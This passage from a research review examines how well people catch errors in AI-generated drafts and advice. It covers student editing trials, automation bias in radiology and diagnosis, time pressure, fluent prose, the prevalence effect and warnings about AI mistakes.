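People also have trouble removing an AI system's style when they try. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked people to write personal texts such as wedding vows and apology letters. The 81 participants in the final analysis wrote some texts alone and produced others by editing AI drafts based on details they had supplied. The researchers compared the texts using a computer model of writing style. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, but the edited texts were still much closer to AI writing than to what the same person wrote alone.

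The participants didn't notice this, and judged the edited texts to be as representative of their style as the ones they had written themselves. Baumler and colleagues built the drafts from participants' own details so that people would edit the style and not the facts, so the result isn't direct evidence about factual errors. But it suggests that editors are poor judges of how much of a draft remains.

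In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), a case study on climate change, experts revised an AI draft of a scientific report. Most of the AI's sentences had a close match in the final version, but that version was longer, and most of its sentences had no match in the draft. A sentence counted as matched even if the experts had reworded it, so these figures may not distinguish a false statement they corrected from one they missed.

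## Whether practice on AI drafts helps students find errors

Practice on AI drafts seems to help students find errors in them, but only a little. In a randomised trial in China, students who had spent four weeks evaluating and revising AI drafts caught 61% of the errors planted in an AI-generated report, compared with 51% for students who had worked without AI. Students were told to look for problems but weren't asked to correct any, so the trial can't show whether practice leads to fewer errors in an edited document.

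Shorter training had little effect in earlier experiments. Consultants trained to use GPT-4 were, if anything, less accurate than those given it without training, and peer reviewers barely improved after a workshop.

### Four ways to divide the work

*Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, by Fan and Chang, reports a trial that began with 744 third-year e-commerce students at a university in central China. Each student wrote four graded reports of 2,500 to 3,000 words, one a week. Fan and Chang randomly assigned the students to four groups. The first group evaluated an AI draft against a marking guide and then revised it. The second wrote their own draft and revised it after getting AI feedback. The third wrote a draft, let the AI revise it, and accepted or rejected each change with a reason. The fourth worked without AI.

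The following week, the 639 students still taking part did three tests without AI. They wrote another report, reviewed a sample manuscript, and searched an AI-generated report of about 1,200 words for errors. That report contained twelve planted errors. Four were false citations, which named sources that didn't exist or misstated what real ones had concluded. Four were logical fallacies, such as arguing in a circle or reversing cause and effect. In the other four, the conclusion didn't fit the evidence, for instance because the data pointed the other way. Students got credit for finding an error only if they also explained what was wrong.

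Students caught 53.9% of the errors on average. This average is less informative than the differences between groups, because the researchers had used a pilot to adjust how hard the errors were to find.

| During the course | Planted errors caught | Unaided report (0–24) | Identifying problems in a manuscript (0–5) | Explaining them (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated AI drafts | 61.2% | 16.0 | 2.68 | 2.77 |
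| Received AI feedback | 52.5% | 14.6 | 2.50 | 2.43 |
| Judged AI edits | 50.8% | 15.9 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| No AI | 51.1% | 14.6 | 2.52 | 2.48 |

Students who had evaluated AI drafts caught about 7.3 of the twelve errors, and those without AI caught about 6.1. That is a gap of about 10 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 5 to 15. The analysis adjusts for false alarms, so indiscriminate marking doesn't explain the gap. The gap was widest for false citations, where the rates were 62% and 48%, but its variation across types of error could be due to chance.

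Evaluating AI drafts also improved students' unaided writing, by about 1.4 points out of 24. These students had let the AI write every first draft for four weeks, yet they wrote better afterward than students who had drafted everything themselves. This is evidence against the idea that people improve as writers only by producing their own first drafts. Feedback from the AI, which Fan and Chang say is the most common arrangement in accounts of classroom practice, had no measurable benefit on any of the tests.

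The students who judged AI edits improved as much in writing as those who evaluated AI drafts, but they were no better at finding errors than students who had never used AI. Fan and Chang suggest that this is because the students considered only changes the AI had proposed, so they never had to search a whole text for errors and weren't shown any the AI had missed. However, these students also saw less AI-written text and had fewer chances to go back over it, and the trial can't separate these explanations.

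### Students who handed the evaluation back

Before the course, students answered questions that scored how readily they let AI make judgements for them, from 1 to 5. Across all four groups, each additional point was associated with a catch rate 4.2 percentage points lower. The difference between the lowest and highest possible scores is about two of the twelve errors.

Students who evaluated AI drafts could chat with the AI while they worked, and some asked it to do the evaluation for them. On average, 28% of their messages asked the AI to judge the text, as in "what is wrong with this paragraph", or to fix it. That share rose by about seven percentage points with each additional point on the delegation scale.

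The benefit to writing also went mostly to students who were reluctant to delegate. For those at the low end of the delegation scale, evaluating AI drafts raised writing scores by about four points out of 24 compared with working without AI. Above a score of 3.45 on that scale, which roughly a third of students exceeded, the estimated advantage was still positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

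Among students who judged AI edits, those inclined to delegate to the AI gained as much as the others. The students had to enter each decision and their reason for it in a form that did not let them consult the AI. Software that prevents delegation may therefore work better than telling students not to delegate, although Fan and Chang did not design the trial to test this.

The data don't show that handing back the evaluation lowered these students' writing scores. Once the analysis accounted for the general inclination to delegate, the share of messages handing back the evaluation no longer predicted scores. Students who like to delegate may also read less closely or revise less, and neither would appear in the message logs. It is also unclear whether practice helped these students less with finding errors, because the lower catch rate is an average over all four groups.

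Students' satisfaction with their own work had almost no correlation (0.015) with how many errors they caught. Their ratings of the work's quality correlated slightly more (0.08), but this correlation disappeared after adjustment for group and earlier writing ability. An instructor therefore can't use students' satisfaction as evidence that an exercise is teaching them to spot errors. But the students were rating their own work, and a student can be pleased with a report while knowing they did badly on the error test. Fan and Chang acknowledge this and say that a direct test would ask students how many errors they thought they had caught.

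### A second university and an earlier study

Fan and Chang repeated part of the trial at a more selective university in the same city, without the group that judged AI edits. Of 126 students, 109 finished. As before, students who had evaluated AI drafts wrote the best unaided reports, averaging 16.6 points, compared with 14.7 after AI feedback and 14.6 without AI. The overall difference between the three groups narrowly missed statistical significance, and the sample was too small to show whether students inclined to delegate gained less. The article gives no catch rates for this university, so the evidence for the ten-point gain in finding errors comes from only one site.

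The trial grew out of a study by Lai, Pan, Guo and Cui of 101 undergraduates learning English, which compared evaluating AI drafts, receiving AI feedback and working without AI. It was a quasi-experiment, meaning the researchers did not randomly assign individual students. As Fan and Chang describe it, students who evaluated AI drafts improved most, followed by those who received AI feedback and then those who worked without AI. The larger trial confirmed the first result but not the second. *Positionings of GenAI in the feedback process*, a 2026 conference abstract that appears to describe the same study, adds that evaluating AI drafts also did more for students' confidence in their writing.

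The earlier study also tested how well students reviewed a manuscript, but Fan and Chang give two incompatible accounts of the result. In their introduction, they write that students in the evaluating role were no better at identifying problems than students without AI. In their results section, they write this about the students who had received AI feedback. If the introduction is right, the earlier study is evidence against practice helping.

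### How far to trust the ten-point gap

One assistant scored every answer on the error test without knowing which group each student was in. A fixed key listed what a student had to say about each error, which limited the room for judgement, but nobody else scored the answers, so it is unknown how often a second scorer would have agreed.

Whether an error counted as caught may have depended on how well the student explained it. In the manuscript review, students who had evaluated AI drafts had a clear advantage only in explaining problems. Some of their extra catches may therefore be faults that other students also noticed but explained badly.

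The test's reliability was 0.62, so roughly 62% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between students. The rest was random noise, which tends to hide differences between groups, so it probably didn't cause the gap. But the noise makes the test a poor guide to any individual student's ability and weakens correlations such as the one with satisfaction.

Fan and Chang report that they wrote their analysis plan before collecting data, but they did not register it, so readers cannot verify the timing. The article does label the analyses they added later.

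The dataset also doesn't record which of twelve classes each student attended. Because the researchers assigned students to groups individually, a good teacher would not have favoured one group. But practice may have worked better in some classes than others, which would make the published confidence intervals too narrow. The standard error would have to more than double before the gap between students who evaluated AI drafts and those without AI could easily be due to chance. I worry more about how closely the test resembled the practice. Students evaluated AI-written reports for a month and were tested on an AI-written report immediately after the last round, so they may not do as well with a legal memo, or six months later.

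### From marking errors to correcting a document

Students who find errors may still fail to correct them. Talkington and Molzahn (2025), in *VArsity*, describe exams at Georgia Tech in which engineering students had to find and correct the errors in ChatGPT's solutions to circuit problems. In 2025, 30 students checked a solution with three errors. They found 56% of the errors on average, close to the average in the Chinese trial, and about half the class corrected the most important ones. In 2023, the solution came from an older version of ChatGPT and had nearly a dozen errors, many of them obvious. Of the 28 students who checked it, 21 found all or nearly all of the errors, but 18 failed to give a fully correct solution.

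These classes were small and had no comparison group, and redesigning a circuit is harder than replacing a citation. An unassisted group matters because someone writing from scratch can make the same error as the AI draft. One student, for example, solved the 2025 problem before looking at ChatGPT's answer, got the same wrong result, and didn't know how to proceed.

People may also catch fewer errors when nobody tells them to look. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), American university students wrote a short proposal and then decided which of eight AI suggestions to adopt. Four of the suggestions were deliberately flawed, including one that cited invented references. The instructors did not prompt students to be critical, and students who only chose which suggestions to adopt accepted 65% of the flawed ones. They therefore rejected 35%, well below the 53.9% of errors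 that students caught in the Chinese error test. The errors and the students were different, so the comparison is only suggestive. The rate could be even lower in ordinary editing, because these students had to decide on each suggestion, whereas an editor can pass over a false sentence without considering it.

Students who had to justify each decision in writing rejected 59% of the flawed suggestions. They also accepted slightly more of the sound ones than students who gave no reasons (86% compared with 81%), so they were not simply rejecting more of everything. Their sensitivity, calculated with the signal-detection formula, was about 1.3, compared with 0.5 for the students who gave no reasons. The Chinese students who judged AI edits also gave a reason for each decision for four weeks, but they were no better at finding errors afterwards. Writing down reasons may help people while they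 are doing it without teaching them a lasting skill.

The manuscript review in the Chinese trial is another hint that practice could help less on tasks other than an error hunt. Students who had evaluated AI drafts scored only 0.16 points out of 5 higher for identifying problems than students without AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

Even if the whole gain carried over to editing, the benefit would be modest. In the invented discharge-letter example, raising the catch rate from 51% to 61% would cut the errors left in an edited letter from about 2.3 to 1.9, which is still more than the 1.5 that doctors leave when writing from scratch.

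The Chinese trial came close to measuring the real version of that comparison. Every student who finished the trial wrote a report without AI, but the raters graded those reports without counting errors. Counting them would have shown how many mistakes students make on their own. If the same students had then corrected a faulty AI report on a similar topic, the researchers could have calculated the net difference in errors and tested whether four weeks of practice changed it.

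## Expertise, time pressure and fluent prose

Experienced doctors are less likely than beginners to follow wrong AI advice, but many still do. People rely more on AI advice under time pressure, and in one luggage-screening experiment they also had more misses and more false alarms. Polished prose seems to keep readers from reporting faults, though perhaps not because it is easier to read. Nearly all of this evidence comes from people choosing a diagnosis, inspecting an image or commenting on a proposal, not editing a document.

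Experiments can isolate the effects of time pressure and fluent prose better than the effect of expertise. Researchers can set a deadline or polish a text for some participants and not others, but they can't give someone ten years of experience. Studies of expertise therefore compare people who also differ in age, seniority and much else.

### Wrong suggestions on medical scans

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. They believed an AI system was suggesting a rating for each scan, but the system was simulated. Its suggestions were all correct for the first 10 scans, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

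In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) with and without AI. The results in the table are for scans on which the AI gave a false alarm.

| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, correct suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated normal, no AI | Brain scans rated normal, false AI alarm |
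|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists rated more than twice as many mammograms correctly as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were also more likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a scan was.

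The mammogram figures compare accuracy after wrong suggestions with accuracy after correct ones, rather than with unaided accuracy. Inexperienced radiologists got a fifth of the scans wrong even with correct suggestions and would probably have done worse alone, so the drop of 60 percentage points probably overstates the harm compared with working unaided. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that 12 errors in 40 scans is a far higher rate than that of systems in clinical use, and that the ratings had no consequences.

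The aneurysm study included readings without AI, in which all three groups did about equally well. The false alarms misled the inexperienced readers badly but didn't mislead the very experienced ones at all, so general skill at reading scans doesn't fully explain the protection. But each cell of the comparison had only 30 readings, and with nine readers in all, one unusually stubborn or trusting person could change the results.

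Experience may protect people less when the AI leaves something out. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the study provides little evidence of how often this happens in a clinic. But it suggests that an omission can lead trained readers to miss cancers they would have found alone, much as a weak draft led beginners to leave the baking powder out of a video description.

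Rating a scan is a classification task, so the catch rates may not carry over to editing. Editors may miss more errors because nothing makes them judge every sentence, as a radiologist must judge every scan. But they may also catch more, because they can often look up a dose or a court case, while a mammogram may stay ambiguous however long the radiologist looks. Senior radiologists caught far more of the errors planted in written reports than residents did, which is the best evidence that experience also helps with text.

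### Doctors given wrong advice by language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and were free to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the doctors got the original recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of the participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

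Doctors given the error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed ones scored 73.3%. The statistically adjusted gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). If these averages cover all six cases, the gap on the three cases with faulty recommendations was probably about twice as large.

All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. The course did not fully protect them from being misled by AI errors, but it may have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether these doctors would have done better alone.

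Teaching people about the weaknesses of AI may address only part of the problem, because they may still be too ready to accept advice in general. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, credited either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 doctors working in dermatology answer 16 multiple-choice questions each, first without AI help. After each answer, the doctors saw the choice of an AI system called CORA, with passages from the medical texts it cited, and could change their answer. They gave 215 wrong answers out of 736 before seeing CORA's choice and 128 afterwards.

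Although the doctors improved overall, they abandoned 23 correct answers while correcting 110 wrong ones. In the 48 cases where the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the correct answer 65% of the time. Doctors in the Baltimore–Washington experiment did much worse, correcting only a third of their faulty drafts. One possible reason for the difference is that Chanda's doctors had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. Nobody reconsidered an answer without CORA, so some of the overall gain may also have come from taking a second look at the question.

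### When experts improve on bad advice

Experts can respond to wrong advice in ways other than accepting or rejecting it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested 228 American intensive-care doctors on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI was a prediction model, not a language model. It had done well on average in the records of 6,928 past patients but worse in complicated cases, and the experiment used complicated cases.

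Each doctor had to choose how to combine fluids with drugs that raise blood pressure. A panel of five specialists had already rated every option. Doctors who saw a single recommended treatment made the best choice 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for unaided doctors. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have made the best choice only 31.8% of the time. The bad advice evidently did no large harm and may even have helped, though the difference from unaided work could be due to chance.

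Doctors who saw the AI's advice chose its exact plan about three times as often as unaided doctors did. But when the advice was poor, they often picked a plan one step away from it, and these plans were much more likely to be the best choice than more distant ones. Sivaraman and colleagues interpret this as doctors adapting the advice, which is close to what a good editor does with a poor draft. A few participants wrote that the recommendation made them think harder about the patient, and one felt as if "someone else was watching over me".

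The doctors may have improved on the AI without judging its advice well. If the best plan happened to lie between a doctor's own preference and the AI's, a doctor who moved halfway toward the AI's plan would arrive at it anyway. The experiment also included no beginners, so it can't show that the doctors improved on the AI because of their expertise.

### Subject knowledge or editing skill

Experience usually brings both subject knowledge and practice at checking documents. A translation study comes closest to separating the two. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026) had 16 researchers in language technology and four translators or linguists correct machine translations of scientific abstracts from English into French. Annotators then marked the errors in the 24 translations that both groups had edited.

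The researchers' and translators' versions differed significantly, especially in terminology and fluency, and Minder and colleagues stress that subject knowledge is important. The researchers' versions averaged 196 words, compared with 177 for the translators' and 175 for the machine's, apparently because subject experts were more inclined to add something.

The study encouraged the researchers to edit abstracts of their own papers. An author knows what the abstract was meant to say, which is a bigger advantage than knowing the field. A fairer test would give specialists drafts by strangers, some inside their field and some outside it. For example, a heart specialist and a skin specialist could each edit letters about both heart and skin patients, so that each would be an expert on some letters and an outsider on the others.

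For now, the case that subject knowledge helps people catch errors is stronger than the case for editing skill or familiarity with AI. It fits the results for radiologists, and someone who knows the right dose should more easily notice a wrong one. Practice on AI drafts made the Chinese students modestly better at finding errors, while training with GPT-4 had no measurable effect on the consultants' accuracy. But a bad draft can also do more harm to an expert's work, and in the law students' revision task, the memos that AI sometimes made worse were the strong ones.

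### Time pressure

In Lijo's model, people who have less time to check find fewer errors, however little they trust the AI. Many people expect deadlines to do further harm by making the checker more trusting. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* quotes an editorial led by Rohan Khera of Yale, which predicts that time pressure will compound the errors caused by automation bias. The prediction is reasonable, but the study that the editorial accompanied did not test it.

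No experiment appears to vary the deadline for people who edit faulty AI drafts. The New York residents had only three minutes to edit each hospital summary, but the limit was the same for all of them. The nearest evidence comes from people who judged images.

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did this alone, then again two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

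The countdown increased the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points when they worked alone, and from 11.7 to 12.2 when they had AI. It also moved their estimates closer to the AI's. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), the average showed a statistically significant rise from 0.49 to 0.55.

Rosbach and colleagues then checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the level of tumour cells that a genetic test requires. In 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side in agreement with the AI. This happened as often with the countdown as without it (19 of 280 estimates in each condition). The mistakes were larger under the countdown, averaging 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe. But there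 were only 19 mistakes in each condition and their sizes varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The AI may not have caused all 38 switches from a correct decision to a wrong one. An expert who estimates the same image twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes give a different answer, and nobody repeated the estimates without AI. Only 29 decisions changed from wrong to correct, even though the AI reduced the average error. Whether the AI helped depends on whether the hospital cares about the percentage or the decision based on it.

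In another experiment, people decided whether two photographs showed the same face. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that participants followed an automated system more under the tightest deadline but did not accept its errors significantly more often. The simulated system made few errors, so the experiment could easily have missed such an effect.

*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* assigned participants to high or low time pressure. The high-pressure group's miss rate for targets was 9.4 percentage points higher than the low-pressure group's, and its false alarm rate for harmless bags was 4.0 percentage points higher. These figures combine bags screened with and without an automated aid.

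Based on the published averages, unhurried participants caught roughly 95% of the targets and raised false alarms on 13% of the harmless bags, while hurried participants caught 85% and raised false alarms on 17%. Sensitivity (d′) therefore fell from about 2.7 to 2.0. Hurried participants seem to have become worse at telling dangerous bags from safe ones. If they had only become more reluctant to raise an alarm, false alarms would have fallen as misses rose.

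*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) supports the same conclusion. Under time pressure, participants were less likely to adopt AI advice that would have corrected a mistake, and less likely to keep a correct answer when the advice was wrong. Participants who stood to lose some of their payment took 40% longer over their own first decision but only 10% longer over the AI's advice, and their accuracy did not improve.

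Distraction may matter more for false statements than for typos. Shafto cites early experiments in which a noisy room made proofreaders miss more errors of meaning but no more misspellings. This is probably because readers recognise a misspelt word almost automatically but have to connect several words or sentences to notice an error of meaning. A doctor correcting drafts on a loud ward might therefore fix every typo and feel that the checking was going well while missing false statements.

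Hurried people may still be better off writing with AI, because deadlines also make unaided work worse. In both the pathology and the face-matching experiments, people under time pressure did better on average with the AI than without it, and in the face-matching task the AI helped most under the tightest deadline. An AI draft may therefore be most useful when people check it least. Whether the help outweighs the errors they miss will depend on how good the draft is.

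### Does fluent text seem truer?

Processing fluency is how easily a person reads or understands something. Psychologists theorize that people take this ease as a sign that a statement is familiar, and take familiarity as a sign that it is true. In a 1977 experiment by Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, people rated statements as more likely to be true if they had seen them in earlier sessions. In 1999 Reber and Schwarz varied only the colour of the print, and people judged statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" to be true slightly more often when the letters stood out clearly from the background.

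In a 2015 experiment by Fazio and colleagues, repetition made false statements seem more believable even to participants who knew the right answer. This is a concern for anyone who relies on an expert to check a draft, but the experiment used single trivia statements and gave participants no particular reason to look for errors.

These results don't show that AI drafts mislead people because they read smoothly. NEJM Clinician, for example, describes plausible-sounding AI errors as a "fluency trap", but the trial it summarises varied only whether the advice was correct. It didn't compare fluent and clumsy versions of the same wrong advice.

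AI text may not be easier to read. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) used a computer model, with no human readers, to predict reading times for human texts and for rewrites by language models. The AI versions were predicted to take about 1.6% more time per word, but they were also about 3% shorter, so the total reading time was nearly the same. The researchers who revised scientific abstracts still found the AI-generated ones readable, perhaps for reasons that don't show up in reading times.

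### An experiment on polished drafts

A 2026 experiment by Atlassian comes closer to a direct test. The company had 903 office workers review a proposal for reducing requests to an IT helpdesk, with two deliberate flaws. The proposal described a self-help website but no way to get employees to use it, and it measured success by visits to the website instead of by the number of requests. Each participant read one of three versions, assigned at random: rough notes, a version that AI had polished, or the polished version with the label "Early Draft" and a request for feedback.

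Reviewers of the polished version were 22% less likely to point out the missing plan, 15% less likely to point out the bad measure and 18% less willing to give feedback. Younger and junior employees accounted for most of the drop, while managers and people over 45 noticed about as much in either version. This is another sign that experience helps people notice flaws in polished prose, though again the experiment measured experience and didn't vary it.

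The result doesn't fit the simplest fluency theory, because reviewers read the polished version 31% more slowly than the rough one and spent 62% more time on it. If both figures describe reading alone, the polished version was between 12% and 24% longer. The two versions would then differ in length as well as polish, and a flaw is harder to find in a longer text.

The "Early Draft" label is a better clue because it removed almost the whole effect, even though the prose was just as polished. Without the label, 37% of reviewers thought the draft was close to final, compared with 21% with it. Reviewers may have noticed the flaws in the unlabelled version but not mentioned them because the work looked finished. They may equally have read it less critically for the same reason. The request for feedback that came with the label could also explain the difference by itself.

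These reviewers thought they were commenting on a colleague's work, whereas someone who edits an AI draft has no colleague to offend and is responsible for the final version. The effect should therefore be weaker for editors if politeness explains most of it, but just as strong if people search less carefully because a text looks finished.

Atlassian sells workplace software for writing and sharing documents, including AI features. It therefore has an interest in concluding that a simple label makes polished drafts safe to circulate, although its main finding doesn't favor AI polish. Its account also omits the catch rates, so a relative fall of 22% could mean a drop from 90% to 70% or from 20% to 16%. A language model classified the reviewers' written answers, and Atlassian doesn't say whether a person checked the model's classifications.

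### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Citations can also make a wrong statement more convincing. Doctors in the dermatology study judged whether each passage CORA cited supported its answer. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support in the citations, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one citation supported CORA.

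Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage on the right disease or drug can make an answer look well supported even when the passage doesn't contain the evidence for it. This resembles the Moses illusion, in which readers miss a wrong name because it fits the topic. An AI memo could similarly mislead a lawyer by citing a real case on the right area of law that doesn't support its claim, even if the lawyer opens the case to check.

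The study did not assign the citations at random, though. Doctors may have seen support in a passage because they already doubted their own answer, or the questions with plausible citations may have been harder. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would present correct and incorrect answers with a passage that supports them, a passage that contradicts them, a passage that only shares their topic, or no passage.

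## Error rates, warnings and interface design

Reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so they are more likely to miss a mistake in a good AI draft than the same mistake in a bad one. Warnings, explanations and prompts meant to make people check AI output more carefully have had mixed results. In one experiment, people who learned how a writing assistant worked wrote letters with more mistakes than people who learned only how to use it. That experiment and one other used prose, but most of the remaining evidence comes from diagrams and images.

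### When people see the AI fail

People rely less on an AI tool after seeing it fail, but the drop can be small. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten diagrams that an AI tool had drawn from written instructions. One, three or five of the diagrams were wrong, depending on the group, and the errors fell on either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The rules made it sensible to bid exactly what they thought a try was worth.

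| Errors in ten diagrams | Average bid | 50 cents × success rate seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

Bids fell by only 6 cents between the best and worst tools, while the expected reward fell by 20 cents. Participants may have bid low on all the tools because they disliked risk or doubted their ability to write good instructions. But even if they expected their instructions to fail 40% of the time, their bids should still have fallen by about 12 cents.

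Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Errors are much harder to spot in documents than they were in these diagrams. Each diagram had three to seven main elements, participants could compare it with a sketch, and the experimenters then showed them a summary with the error rate. A doctor who edits discharge letters learns only about the errors she notices. If 30% of the drafts contain an error and she catches 40% of those errors, she will see a mistake in 12% of the drafts and may conclude that the AI is much more accurate than it is. The experiment also measured how willing participants were to use a tool, not how carefully they checked its work.

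### The prevalence effect

Psychologists call the tendency to miss rare things the prevalence effect. In a typical experiment, people look for a T among many Ls on a screen and say whether it is there. When the T appears on 10% of screens or fewer, untrained people can miss it 40% of the time or more, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

The effect also occurs among professionals. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) had specialists read mammograms in two conditions, one where half the scans showed cancer and one where 1% did. The specialists missed cancers in the second condition that they found in the first. They believed these scans were part of their ordinary work, so they had, if anything, more reason to be careful. Real screening is closer to the second condition. *Use-inspired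 basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women in North America.

*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that people who seldom find a target look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there. They also become more reluctant to report a target, so they raise fewer false alarms but also catch fewer targets. This reluctance is often reasonable, just as an editor should demand stronger evidence before changing a statement in a draft with few errors.

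*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people miss an AI system's errors. Online participants searched for a letter T while a simulated AI system drew a box around any letter it identified as the target. In one experiment, the system's accuracy ranged from 50% to 95% between groups. Even a poor system made the task easier when it was right, but people using a very accurate one were less likely to notice its mistakes. Participants also found it much easier to reject a box around the wrong letter than to find a T that the system had left unmarked. The unmarked T resembles an error of omission in a draft, because nothing on the screen draws attention to it.

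The effect suggests that experiments with many planted errors overestimate the share of errors people catch at work. If faulty drafts had been rarer in the Baltimore–Washington experiment, the doctors might have corrected even fewer than a third of them.

Adding reviewers helps only if one person's objection is enough to get an error corrected. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports a study in which individuals missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the items were targets. Pooling more people's answers didn't reduce the misses, because most people had made the same mistake. But when two people edit a letter in turn, the second can correct an error the first overlooked.

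### What happens as AI improves

The prevalence effect reduces the benefit of better AI, but it will rarely make finished documents worse. Let p be the share of drafts with an error and m the share of those errors that reviewers miss, so pm is the share of documents that go out with an error. If a new model reduces p to a tenth of its former value, pm can rise only if m grows more than tenfold.

Suppose the share of faulty drafts falls from 20% to 2%, and reviewers used to miss 30% of the errors. Before the improvement, 6% of documents went out with an error. Afterwards, the figure can't exceed 2%, even if reviewers stop reading altogether. Only reviewers who used to catch more than 90% of errors could send out more errors than before. The well-informed worker in Lijo's model caught errors at that rate, which is why better drafts did not reduce that worker's errors.

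This argument holds even if the remaining errors are subtler, but it is based only on the number of errors, not the harm they do. It also doesn't support relying on human review as a safeguard. A hospital that measured how often its doctors caught a weak model's errors may be relying on a figure that no longer applies.

### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

Airports use software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage so that security staff don't get used to harmless bags. The software tells the screener afterwards that the image was a test. Many countries require this, mainly for training and monitoring performance.

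Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether probe trials, which are extra screens with feedback, help people find real targets. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T that appeared on 10% of screens. Students found more of the real targets when the researchers added 50 probe trials, either in one block or spread through the session. They also searched a little longer before giving up (3.0 seconds instead of 2.8), and false alarms stayed rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that false alarms rose in an older experiment on the same idea.

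A hospital could copy the method by planting errors in a few drafts, as long as its software blocked those letters until someone removed the errors. But in later experiments by Becker and colleagues, students benefited mainly when the test targets looked like the real ones. So doctors who practiced on wrong doses might not get better at noticing a missing allergy. The benefit also seemed to come from making targets appear more common, so it might fade if doctors learned to recognize the test drafts.

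Becker and colleagues list several remedies that failed, including a forced delay before answering and a display of the areas the person had not yet looked at. The effect did disappear when researchers asked people which item most resembled a target, instead of whether a target was present. It returned when another team also asked whether that item really was a target. An editor could likewise pick out the most doubtful sentence in a draft and then decide that it is fine.

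### Warnings about AI errors

Many AI tools carry a notice that they can make mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute report three experiments on whether such notices help. Participants sorted pictures of invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI system suggested an answer for 60 samples and was wrong about ten of them, always the ones with a particular mix of cells. Participants then sorted 25 more samples without the AI's suggestions. The table shows how often they misclassified samples with the mix that the AI got wrong.

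| Experiment | Information about the AI | Wrong with AI on | Wrong after AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | 20% of its advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of its advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | None on accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people) | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
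| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

The second experiment gives the best evidence for warnings. The error rate fell by nearly half when participants saw a short message saying that AI systems can be biased and make errors, though the message explained only about 4% of the variation between participants. The third experiment repeated the procedure with the same message, but the warning made no clear difference while the AI was on.

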